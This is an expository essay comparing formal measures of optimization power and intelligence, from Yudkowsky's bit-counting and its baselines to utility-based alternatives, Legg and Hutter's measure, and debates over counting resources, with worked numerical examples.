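Optimization is compatible with the second law of thermodynamics, by which total entropy never decreases. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky illustrated this with a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows which way it is set, so it has 1 bit of entropy. Someone then forces it into the position that saves the world. The laws of physics don't let two different states of the universe turn into exactly the same state, so some trace of the switch's old position must remain, perhaps in a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. The switch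 has lost 1 bit of entropy, and its surroundings have gained at least 1 bit.

The person cares a lot about the switch and not at all about the photon, so the world has become more orderly in the ways that matter to her. According to Yudkowsky, optimization is possible only because optimizers don't care about most of the universe. Someone who cared equally about every detail of every photon would lose as much order as she gained.

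### How much depends on the baseline

We can extend the earlier example of eight equally likely outcomes by adding 1,016 others, all worse than the original eight. If all 1,024 are equally likely, the second-best outcome has an optimization power of 9 bits instead of 2, although the optimizer has done nothing different.

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme example. Suppose the best outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and the other possible outcomes include a huge number in which they break. If one just counts outcomes, anything that leaves the laws of physics alone looks like a superb optimizer. The reader suggested weighting each outcome by its probability in the optimizer's absence, which would give violations of physics practically zero weight, however many were listed.

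This correction is right, but it requires finding the probabilities. Another reader concluded that finding the right baseline is "the entire problem", after comparing getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. Getting the desert taco should count for more bits, and it does if the baseline gives it a lower probability. But anyone who knows how much lower has already worked out most of what they were supposed to learn from the measure.

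A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked how to choose a measure for real-world solutions, which are usually too numerous to count. Treating all the possibilities as equally likely doesn't determine the measure. Suppose a machine makes cubes with sides of up to 10 centimetres, its owner wants them as large as possible, and it makes one with 9-centimetre sides. If every length is equally likely, 10 percent of cubes would be at least as good, and the result is worth 3.3 bits. If every volume is equally likely, the share is 27 percent and the result is worth 1.9 bits.

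It is also unclear what the baseline should leave out. *Measuring Optimization Power* refers to the absence of optimization in general. A summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) refers instead to how unlikely the result would be without the particular process being measured. Suppose a robot tidies a room that would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy by itself. If the baseline has no optimizers, the robot gets 11 bits. But if the room's owner would have tidied it half the time, a baseline that removes only the robot gives the robot 1 bit.

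Yudkowsky noted that people tend to use their own abilities as the baseline. A solution that seems obvious to them earns little credit, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find it. Suppose a random guess solves a problem one time in a million, while half of all people solve it. A program that solves it gets about 20 bits compared with random guessing but only 1 bit compared with people. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought this was one reason many people said there had been no progress in AI. Programs of the time often couldn't match solutions that people found obvious, so they appeared to have no intelligence.

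### Whether knowledge removes the surprise

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that if optimization power is a kind of surprise, it might seem to disappear once someone understands the optimizer. A programmer who writes an optimization algorithm may know exactly where it will end up, but the algorithm is still optimizing. Baker argued that on Yudkowsky's definition, nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. He compared this definition to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world.

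The reply was that surprise should be measured from the viewpoint of someone who assumes there is no optimizer. In the discussion's example of a tidying robot, the builder can be sure that the robot will tidy the room and still give it 11 bits, because 1 in 2,048 is the chance of the room becoming tidy without the robot. Learning more can even raise the score. If the builder discovers that this chance is only 1 in 4,096, the robot gets 12 bits.

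Another participant objected that the world actually goes only one way, and that the room without the robot exists only in someone's mind. The robot's defender suggested running a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice, putting the robot in it only one of those times, and recording what happened each time.

The experiment shows that the comparison can be about the world, but estimating a probability of 1 in 2,048 would take many thousands of runs, with small differences in the room between them. If every run began in exactly the same state and nothing happened by chance, the room without the robot would turn out the same way every time. If it always stayed untidy, the baseline probability of a tidy room would be zero and the robot's optimization power would be infinite.

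In a world without chance, complete knowledge would give each result a score of zero if the room would have turned out at least as well without the robot, and infinity otherwise. It therefore would not make every optimizer vanish, as Baker feared it would. A score in between requires some uncertainty in the baseline, and whoever calculates the score has to decide how much.

### Whether a high score is evidence of an optimizer

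Scientists often report a *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Optimization power is the logarithm of the reciprocal of a similar probability, that of getting a result at least as good without an optimizer. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this invites a well-known mistake, which is to judge from that probability alone whether an optimizer was present. To judge this, one has to compare how probable the actual result would be with an optimizer and without one.

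The reader imagined knowing that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 times. Suppose an optimizer falls short of 100 bits one time in a million. Chance produces a result between 10 and 11 bits with a probability of 1/1,024 minus 1/2,048, or 1/2,048, while the optimizer produces one with a probability of at most one in a million. A result in this range is therefore at least 488 times as likely without the optimizer, and the odds that it was present should fall by at least that factor.

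The conclusion changes if little is known about the optimizer's power. If it is equally likely to achieve anything from 0 to 100 bits, it will score between 10 and 11 bits about one time in a hundred. This is about 20 times as often as such a score would occur by chance, so the result now favours an optimizer. A result between 20 and 21 bits would favour one by about 21,000 to 1.

Yudkowsky's post partly allows for this, since it says that some of the evidence has to go towards inferring how powerful the optimizer is. But the objection rules out treating 10 bits of optimization power as 10 bits of evidence. The score can still describe how rare an achievement was, once one knows by other means what produced it. A defender of the measure made a similar distinction in the 2023 discussion, pointing out that length measures how much of an object there is without defining what an object is.

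### Trials and difficult searches

Two optimizers that achieve the same outcome get the same score, even if one succeeded on its first attempt and the other on its billionth. Some readers of the 2008 posts objected that the measure ignores the number of trials and the difficulty of the search.

A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* described two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two outputs qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be an audio file of a nice-sounding song. Many more outputs qualify, and each doubling of their number lowers the score by one bit. The song therefore scores lower, even though it is much harder to produce than the first output, which takes only a few lines of code.

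Yudkowsky replied that producing the string of identical bits looks easy because people see the solution immediately. He argued that someone who could only submit random outputs and find out whether each was acceptable would succeed at the song sooner. Another commenter answered that this changes the task. If the feedback also showed how close each output had come, someone could correct the string piece by piece, while the song would still be hard.

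*How to measure optimisation power* (2012), another LessWrong discussion, includes a contributor's example of two tasks with equal scores. One is subtraction, or finding the number $y$ for which $x + y = z$ when $x$ and $z$ are given. The other is to make a logical formula true by choosing which of its variables are true and which are false. If $y$ has 300 binary digits, the formula has 300 variables, and each task has one solution, a random guess succeeds at either task with probability $2^{-300}$, so both solutions are worth 300 bits. A computer can subtract almost instantly, but nobody knows a method that solves every such formula efficiently, and a machine that had one would be far more powerful in the ordinary sense.

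Yudkowsky agreed that some searches are easier than others, but thought there was no absolute scale of easiness. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves in small steps, while a person can calculate where the slope leads and jump ahead. The slope has no single difficulty that applies to both, so he used random selection as his baseline. This is a reasonable choice for measuring results, but the subtraction example shows that such a measure reveals little about the method.

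Tim Tyler, commenting on Yudkowsky's *Optimization*, pointed out that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best, would usually get the highest score even though it is one of the crudest methods. A participant in the 2012 discussion replied that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has. For example, an AI that someone will smash in a year has only that year to search. If it tries a billion random possibilities a second, it makes about $2^{55}$ attempts and can expect a result of about 55 bits. Reaching 100 bits in the same way would take tens of trillions of years.

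Yudkowsky's critic in that discussion largely accepted the reply, but noted that a search's score after ten minutes differs from its score after ten years. The measure therefore applies to a particular run by a particular system, not to an algorithm in itself. Yudkowsky accounted for resources separately, by defining intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used.

Yudkowsky also distinguished optimization power from what impresses people. If Deep Blue exerts 20 bits of optimization power in each of 100 unrelated chess games, its total is 2,000 bits. But people tend to give it no more credit for all its games than they would give for writing the program, which was done only once. To account for this, he suggested asking how hard it is to find an algorithm that performs the task.

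One could do this by using random programs as the baseline. Suppose a 50-bit program can print ten million 0s. Coin tosses would produce that program with a probability of $2^{-50}$, so the first of the two output tasks is now worth at most 50 bits instead of almost ten million. The song is probably worth much more, unless some very short program happens to compose one. This fits the ordinary idea of difficulty better, but program length depends on the reference machine, so the baseline now depends on the same arbitrary choice as universal intelligence.

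### Comparing the baseline with the prior

A baseline assigns probabilities to the outcomes of one situation, unlike the prior in Legg and Hutter's measure, which assigns weights to environments. AIXI uses its prior to choose actions, but an optimizer need not know the baseline. For example, natural selection has no beliefs about probabilities.

Under the same preferences, the better of two outcomes always has at least as much optimization power, whichever baseline one uses. The outcomes at least as good as the better one are all at least as good as the worse one too, so their total probability can't be larger. Universal intelligence rankings, however, can reverse when the reference machine changes, and Hibbard's chess machine shows that such a change can put a chess specialist above an agent that excels at everything else.

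The protection disappears when optimizers want different things. Suppose one person wants heads and gets ten out of ten, while another wants tails and gets nine out of ten. If the coin is fair, the first scores 10 bits and the second about 6.5. If it normally lands heads 90 percent of the time, the first scores 1.5 bits and the second about 26.7. Yudkowsky chose a measure of rarity partly to compare minds with different preferences, but in those comparisons the baseline can determine which mind scores higher.

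The choice of baseline can also change the ranking of actions with uncertain results, even when the preferences stay the same. Suppose one action gives an even chance of the best and the worst outcome, and another guarantees a middling one. If the baseline probability is 1/1,024 for the best outcome and 1/2 for a middling outcome or better, the gamble has an expected power of 5 bits and the safe action has 1 bit. If those baseline probabilities are instead 1/8 and 1/4, the gamble has 1.5 bits and the safe action has 2.

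One advantage of a baseline is that people can sometimes check it. They can toss a coin thousands of times without interfering, or leave many untidy rooms alone, and correct their probabilities. No experiment of this kind can identify the right reference machine, because the prior covers every computable environment, including ones that don't exist. For a Toyota Corolla, though, the baseline is almost as hard to check as the prior. Yudkowsky compared the car both with all possible arrangements of its atoms and with only those that form a working vehicle. The second comparison gives a much lower score, and no experiment could show which is correct.

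## Measures of optimization that count how much better an outcome is

Yudkowsky's optimization power depends on how an outcome ranks, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose chance alone would make the car owner from the earlier example equally likely to end up with no car, a car without air conditioning, or a car with it. Chance would do at least as well as a car without air conditioning two times in three, so getting that car scores about 0.58 bits. The score is the same whether her utilities for the three outcomes are 0, 9 and 10, so that she has nearly everything she wanted, or 0, 1 and 10, so that the car is nearly worthless to her. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that the score should be higher in the first case.

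Stuart Armstrong raised a similar objection in *How to measure optimisation power*. He wrote that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only a tiny bit better, and Armstrong saw no reason to fear such an AI. In the discussion that followed, one reader considered this a merit of the measure because it shows that the problem leaves little room for improvement. Another imagined a problem in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization power is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more can add at most 0.01. Both readers were right about such problems, but one needs to know the solutions' values, not just the number of bits, to tell whether a problem is of this kind.

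The omission matters more when results are uncertain. In the earlier example with eight outcomes, an even chance of the best and the fourth best scored the same as a guaranteed second best. If the best outcome is worth a million and the others are each worth less than 10, the gamble is far better. If the second best is instead worth 999,999, the guarantee is far better.

Adding every possible gamble to the list of outcomes and ranking them all by expected utility does not necessarily solve this problem. If the baseline spreads its probability evenly over this infinite list, it gives zero probability to options as good as getting the best outcome for certain, so that outcome has infinite optimization power. If a gamble's score is still the average of its results' scores, a one-in-a-trillion chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, also scores infinity, although nearly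 every alternative is better.

### Why the units must not matter

A measure that uses utilities has to allow for their arbitrary units. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximizing the expected value of a utility function. The choices don't determine the function's zero point or unit, which are arbitrary like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

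Doubling the utilities 0, 9 and 10 and adding 5 gives 5, 23 and 25. The owner should still refuse to stake her car on a coin toss between the best outcome and the worst, since the toss has an expected utility of 15 and keeping the car has a utility of 23. The gap between the worst outcome and the second best is still nine tenths of the gap between the worst and the best. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that only such ratios of differences in utility are meaningful, so a measure that changes when the units change is suspect.

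The simplest candidate, the gain in expected utility, fails this test just as average utility did. In 2012 Alex Altair tentatively suggested dividing the rate at which expected utility changes by the absolute value of expected utility, so that a constant positive score would mean exponential growth. For a single action, this becomes the gain divided by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility. Raising expected utility from 2 to 3 then scores 0.5, and doubling every utility doesn't change the score. But adding 8 to every utility makes the same improvement a rise from 10 to 11, which scores only 0.1. *What is optimization power, formally?* describes Altair's attempt as promising but inconclusive.

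### Measuring from the worst outcome

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome, which makes the zero point and the unit irrelevant. Instead of the baseline probability of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, the new measure uses their share of the baseline's expected utility above the worst outcome. If $u_w$ is the utility of the worst outcome, the score in bits is

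$$\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y} p(y)\,(u(y) - u_w)}{\sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)\,(u(y) - u_w)}.$$

Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The best one accounts for two thirds of the total, so reaching it scores about 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1000 and a probability of zero raises that score to about 1.58 bits, because the original three are now 1000, 1001 and 1002 above the worst, and the best one accounts for almost exactly a third of the total.

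*Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the measure because of such additions, but claims that they can make the score arbitrarily low. With this formula, they raise it. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the relative differences between the real outcomes shrink and the score approaches Yudkowsky's. An outcome that can't happen can therefore remove the information the measure was meant to include, which is enough reason to reject the measure.

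The measure also fails the test that motivated it. The worst outcome adds nothing to the total, so with three outcomes, the total comes entirely from the other two. The car without air conditioning therefore scores zero bits, whether its utility is 9 or 1. The car with air conditioning scores 0.93 bits if the other car's utility is 9 and 0.14 bits if it is 1, so the score is lower when the best outcome is much better than the rest.

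### Turning utilities into description lengths

Another approach converts utilities into bits directly. John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) shows that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a suitable code. In its example, the code has short descriptions for worlds that contain a house and long ones for worlds that contain only piles of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

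An efficient code describes an outcome of probability $q$ in $\log_2 (1/q)$ bits. Wentworth's code uses made-up probabilities that are higher for better outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, these are

$$q(x) = \frac{2^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z},$$

where $\alpha$ is any positive number and $Z$ is the sum of $2^{\alpha u}$ over all the outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of $x$ then has a length of

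$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q(x)} = \log_2 Z - \alpha\, u(x) \text{ bits.}$$

$Z$ is the same for every outcome, so each unit of utility shortens the description by $\alpha$ bits. The expected description length for an action is $\log_2 Z$ minus $\alpha$ times its expected utility. The action with the highest expected utility therefore has the shortest one.

If the utilities are 0, 1 and 2 and $\alpha$ is 1, the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the description lengths are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Going from the worst outcome to the best shortens the description by 2 bits. If the utilities are doubled to 0, 2 and 4, the lengths become 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits, and going from worst to best shortens the description by 4 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is exact but the bits are just units of utility, so they can't measure how much optimization has taken place.

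Halving $\alpha$ would bring the saving back to 2 bits, but the theory doesn't determine $\alpha$. One might try to infer it from behaviour. Suppose a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to $2^{\alpha u}$, so she usually but not always picks the best. If she picks one option eight times as often as another that is worth one unit less, $\alpha$ is 3. But a more careful person with the same preferences would have a higher $\alpha$, so an $\alpha$ inferred this way partly measures how reliably people choose.

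A reader of Wentworth's post, localdeity, objected that optimizing the world need not shrink the range of possibilities by much. If someone hates a random quarter of a world's $2^{100}$ possible states and likes the rest equally, specifying a state she likes still takes 99.58 bits. Avoiding the hated states therefore narrows the range by only 0.42 bits, however much she hates them. Yudkowsky's score is also 0.42 bits if all the states are equally likely. In Wentworth's code, by contrast, a liked state and a hated state could differ in length by one bit or a thousand, depending on $\alpha$ and the utilities.

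Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the equivalence could work for someone who always wants more paperclips, since utility would have no upper limit but a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Suppose each paperclip is worth one unit and $\alpha$ is 1. If the world has room for 9 paperclips, describing a full world takes about 1 bit and an empty one about 10. If it has room for 999, a full world still takes about 1 bit, but an empty one takes about 1,000. With unlimited room, every description is infinitely long, but an extra paperclip still saves one bit, so Wentworth tracks only the differences in length.

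Wentworth hoped that the equivalence would help to explain what utility maximizers do. The expected length of a description is the entropy of the actual outcomes plus a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical. Maximizing utility therefore means reducing the sum of how unpredictable the world is (the entropy) and how far it is from the model behind the code (the divergence). If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the expected code length is 1.81 bits, of which 1.58 are entropy and 0.22 are divergence. Guaranteeing the best outcome reduces the length to 0.81 bits, because the entropy falls to zero while the divergence rises to 0.81. So maximizing utility is the same as making the world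 resemble the model only if the entropy can't change.

### Six conditions and what they leave

One can also start from the properties that a measure should have. Six seem reasonable for a score that compares an action with the baseline:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities have only a small effect on the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number has no effect.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities has no effect.
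4. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
5. An action with a higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. The score of an action with uncertain results is the average of its results' scores.

Leaving aside an optimizer that is indifferent between all outcomes, every measure that satisfies all six has the form

$$OP(a) = \frac{\mathbf{E}_a(u) - \mathbf{E}_0(u)}{s},$$

where $\mathbf{E}_a(u)$ is the expected utility of the action, $\mathbf{E}_0(u)$ is that of the baseline, and $s$ is a positive number that doubles when the utilities double. In other words, the score is the gain in expected utility, expressed in some unit.

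The proof relies on an uncertain action's score being the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. Ranking gambles by average score must give the same order as ranking them by expected utility. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the scores must therefore be the utilities with a different zero point and unit. The zero point is the baseline's expected utility, because an action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.

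For example, $s$ could be the gap between the best and the worst utility. The car without air conditioning then scores 0.27 if it is worth 9 and −0.27 if it is worth 1, a kind of difference that the ranking misses. But the score barely reflects rarity. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. Success scores 0.999 if it would happen by chance once in 1,024 tries and 0.999999 if once in about a million, while Yudkowsky's measure gives 10 and 20 bits.

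This is discouraging for anyone who hoped that a theory of optimization would reveal more than expected utility does, but it doesn't rule out a useful measure, because much depends on $s$. If $s$ is the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, the same two successes score about 32 and 1,024, and adding an impossible outcome doesn't change the scores. However, the score is undefined if every possible outcome under the baseline has the same utility, and the scores of independent achievements don't add up as bits do.

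Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment, suggested a measure that abandons the averaging condition. He starts with how much an action disturbs the baseline, whether for better or worse, and measures this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least as much expected utility:

$$OP(a) = \min_{p'} \left\{ D(p \,\|\, p') : \mathbf{E}_{p'}(u) \ge \mathbf{E}_a(u) \right\}.$$

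An action that changes a great deal for little benefit therefore gets credit only for the benefit. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance that would make up the loss.

Suppose the owner is certain to get the car without air conditioning and it is worth 9. The smallest disturbance that gives an expected utility of 9 changes the probabilities of the three outcomes from 1/3 each to 1/15, 1/3 and 3/5, and the score is about 0.49 bits. If the car is worth 1, she would do better on average under the baseline, and the score is about −0.51 bits.

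Garrabrant's measure thus distinguishes the two cases, and its scores are in bits. But guaranteeing the best car scores infinity, even though it would come up by chance one time in three, because $D(p \,\|\, p')$ is infinite if any outcome possible under $p$ is impossible under $p'$. Swapping the two distributions would give 1.58 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's score.

| Measure | Conditions it fails |
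|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's ranking | Small changes, zero for no gain, higher score for higher expected utility |
| Share of utility above the worst outcome | The same three |
| Altair's ratio | Adding a constant |
| Bits saved in Wentworth's code | Multiplying by a positive number |
| Garrabrant's smallest disturbance | Averaging |

If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, Yudkowsky's measure gives the second best 0.58 bits. It gives an even chance of the best and the worst an average of 0.79 bits, although that gamble has a lower expected utility, 2 instead of 3.

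This is a fault if optimization power should measure how difficult an action is, but not if it should measure how useful the action is. Suppose someone wants to earn as much as possible and can either take a menial job or rob a stranger at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the fifth condition requires it to score higher, even though the robbery may be much harder to pull off.

### Whether optimization needs more than a ranking

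Altair later concluded that a theory of optimization doesn't need utilities. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he described optimization as movement up an ordering, and argued that only agents need a utility function, because they have to choose between actions with uncertain results. In his example, an agent starts in the middle of five states, ranked from A at the bottom to E at the top. One action gives a 30 percent chance of B and a 70 percent chance of D, and another gives a 40 percent chance of A and a 60 percent chance of E. If the states are equally spaced in utility, the actions are equally good. If the gap between D and E is larger than the other gaps, the second action is better. The agent can't choose from the ranking alone, because it doesn't include the size of the gaps.

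According to Altair, natural selection involves no such choice. Mutations occur at random, and some of the organisms that carry them die. If he is right, the 0.58 bits for the car without air conditioning correctly measure optimization, and the owner's utilities matter only when she has to decide what to do. A participant in the discussion agreed that this would make the supposed defect in Yudkowsky's measure less serious.

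Altair said that he had never needed to attach weights to the ordering, but that he had worked only in settings without chance. Nobody has to compare gambles in such settings, so his experience is weak evidence that a ranking is enough elsewhere.

Even when no chance is involved, a ranking can also be insufficient if the world passes through several states and all of them matter. Suppose one process keeps the world at rank 3 for three days, and another takes it through ranks 1, 3 and 5, where a higher number is better. The first process does better if we compare their worst days, the second does better if we compare their best days, and they tie if we compare their median days. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that choosing between such comparisons adds another free parameter. Averaging the ranks would avoid this choice, but it assumes that every step up the ranking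 is equally valuable.

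## Whether intelligence should count the resources used

The measures of optimization in the last two sections depend on what an optimizer achieves, not on the resources it uses. Yudkowsky distinguishes both from intelligence, which he defines in *Measuring Optimization Power* as "efficient cross-domain optimization". On this view, an intelligent system achieves unlikely results on many kinds of problems while using few resources. Legg and Hutter also require success on many kinds of problems, but they don't require efficiency, so a machine that needed a memory larger than the universe could still count as highly intelligent under their definition.

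### What Yudkowsky adds to optimization power

The word "cross-domain" excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky also wanted the definition to credit unexpected shortcuts. Plucking the opponent's queen off the board breaks the rules of chess, but *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* points out that the equivalent in real life is creative.

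Yudkowsky's definition includes the word "efficient" largely because of natural selection, which works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. But it has had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, $10^{44}$ experiments. He expected that human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would make far better products. So natural selection has great optimization power but, by his definition, little intelligence.

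Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it uses. He had once heard an AI researcher propose measuring intelligence by memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, but he thought these belonged in the divisor, as resources. A reader objected that if intelligence were the ability to shape the world, amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it would only make him less powerful, and that if he could still shape the world as he wished, he must be very intelligent.

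The definition doesn't specify which domains count or how much weight each gets. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* noted that the No Free Lunch theorems seem to rule out counting all of them, and asked for an example. Legg and Hutter's sum does specify the domains and their weights, though the weights depend on the reference machine.

### Legg's objection to counting bits

In a comment on *Optimization*, Legg told Yudkowsky, as had the readers who compared easy and hard searches, that a target's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a gigantic space can be easy to find if a smooth slope leads straight to it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has no structure or a deceptive one.

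Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to the centre of a space with many dimensions. Suppose the space has 100 coordinates, each with 1,024 possible values, and the centre is where they are all zero. A random guess has a probability of $2^{-1000}$ of finding it, so success is worth 1,000 bits. But a program that moves each coordinate towards zero, one unit at a time, needs at most 51,200 steps. Finding the 40-bit combination of a lock that gives no hint until it opens is worth only 40 bits, but takes about 550 billion attempts on average.

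Legg concluded that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a "powerful mind" in any reasonable sense. One reader thought that some transformation could make hard and easy spaces comparable. Legg answered that sorting all the points from best to worst would always turn a hard problem into an easy one, but the sorting would already have solved the problem.

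Yudkowsky replied that Legg was conflating the difficulty people feel in solving a problem, the optimization power exerted in solving it, and the intelligence used. Deep Blue might seem trivial to a far more intelligent programmer, but it would play chess just as well. Yudkowsky added that optimization may not be interesting until it works across several domains or in unknown ones.

This last point is his best answer to Legg, because a program that can only move downhill is useless against the lock. Dividing by resources makes the problem worse. The first program scores about 0.02 bits per step and the lock-picker about 0.00000000007 bits per attempt, so the simple algorithm on the easy problem looks hundreds of millions of times better.

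### The giant look-up table

Several definitions of intelligence mention limited resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, called intelligence the ability to use such resources optimally to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter considered this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are not, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

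They also argued that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They still considered efficiency important and described finding the algorithms with the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI.

The philosopher Ned Block had described a machine that tests this position. It passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. But it only looks up each reply in an enormous table of questions and answers. Block argued that the machine would appear intelligent but have no real intelligence. His argument requires only that the table be logically possible. It could never exist in practice, because an alphabet of 30 symbols allows about $10^{1477}$ possible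 messages of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the same challenge applies to their measure, and to every test that looks only at behaviour. They did not care whether an agent used a clever algorithm or an "unfeasibly gigantic look-up table". An agent with a very high score could solve a huge range of problems, which was what mattered to them. Others have wanted to look inside the machine. David Dowe, for example, proposed extending the Turing test to require a compressed representation of the subject matter, which would exclude the look-up table.

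Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a finite lookup table that copies an agent's actions for enough cycles can score as close to the agent as one likes, provided the agent can receive only finitely many different signals. This is because the total reward in each environment is at most 1, so after enough cycles there is almost none left to earn. With two possible signals per cycle, copying 100 cycles takes about $10^{30}$ entries.

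Their reply is convincing about what the table could do, but less convincing in claiming that resource limits are superfluous. The environment in their formula waits for the agent, so the time the agent takes to choose an action does not affect its score. A program that took a million years to choose each move would score the same as one that chose the same moves in a second. A real opponent would not wait, so a real test would penalize the slow program.

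The formula does count how much experience an agent needs. Legg and Hutter note that it tests how quickly an agent learns from past data, and that one could call a fast learner "data efficient".

An efficiency clause excludes the table only if it counts the right resource. The table needs an enormous amount of memory, but it could find each reply quickly by following one branch for each character typed, so it would be extremely efficient if only time counted. Something must also have worked out all the answers in advance. Yudkowsky mentioned that, instead of dividing by resources, one could measure how much earlier optimization a system needed to achieve its results. Most of the credit for the table's replies would then go to whatever filled it in.

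### Which resources, and at what price

Suppose two programs plan delivery routes and find equally good ones, worth 30 bits each.

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Memory | 64 gigabytes | 2 gigabytes |
| Bits per second | 3 | 0.3 |
| Bits per gigabyte | 0.47 | 15 |

The first program is ten times as efficient with time, and the second is 32 times as efficient with memory. One could combine the two resources by giving them prices. If a second of computing and a gigabyte of memory each cost 1 cent, the first program costs 74 cents and the second costs 102. If memory rises to 2 cents per gigabyte, the first costs 138 cents and the second 104. The rise in the price of memory would therefore make the second program the more intelligent of the two.

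In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky was sceptical of using market prices in this way because it only passes the problem of valuation to hedge funds, and a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid prices. Prices also could not measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because the economy sets them. Observing how a mind uses its own resources does not help much either. If it treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing power, memory may be twice as valuable, or the mind may be bad at using its processors.

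Even with a single resource, division can give strange results. Yudkowsky imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably better designed. The first may be guessing at random. If each guess takes one operation, the best of a trillion guesses will typically be about a one-in-a-trillion result, which is worth 40 bits. Another trillion guesses would add only one bit, and reaching 80 bits would take about $10^{24}$ guesses.

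Dividing by the resources used also favors stopping early. When there are very many equally likely outcomes, a single random guess scores 1.44 bits on average for one operation, while a trillion guesses score about 0.00000000004 bits per operation. By this standard, a program that guesses once and stops is tens of billions of times more intelligent than one that keeps guessing until it finds a good outcome.

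One way to avoid this is to subtract the bits that random guessing would achieve with the same number of operations. The first mind then scores 0 and the second about 39. Levin's complexity, which the C-Test uses, accounts for time similarly, adding one bit each time the running time doubles. However, subtraction doesn't settle how to count memory, energy or data.

### Hanson's production functions

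The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He proposed using a *production function*, which gives a system's output on a task for every combination of inputs. It would show, for example, how much the planner's routes would improve with one more gigabyte of memory. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky asked whether dividing the extra output by the extra input was much less naive than dividing the totals. Using the extra amounts is better in at least one respect, since it would distinguish a random guesser, which gains one bit from its second trillion operations, from a mind that gains 40.

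Yudkowsky also objected that economists usually deal with goods that come in interchangeable units, while the products of thought mostly do not. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If someone writes an essay by drawing on a thousand memories, it is unclear how much she has produced or how much she has used up.

He conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This would put human engineers above natural selection, but it would leave many pairs unranked, including the two route planners. Rankings can also change with the amount of resources. In Legg and Veness's experiments, MC-AIXI beat the Q-learners in long trials but not in short ones. One commenter suggested that the measure include how well a mind can use additional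 resources. A human mind with ten times as much memory, for example, might be overwhelmed.

Another commenter questioned whether a definition of intelligence should account for efficiency separately, arguing that something is a resource only if spending it on one goal makes it unavailable for another. On this view, efficiency matters for intermediate goals but not for everything an agent ultimately wants, because there is nothing else to spend the savings on. For example, a delivery company that wants cheap routes already ranks a cheap route above an expensive one, so dividing by the cost as well would count it twice.

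### What separates intelligence from wealth and power

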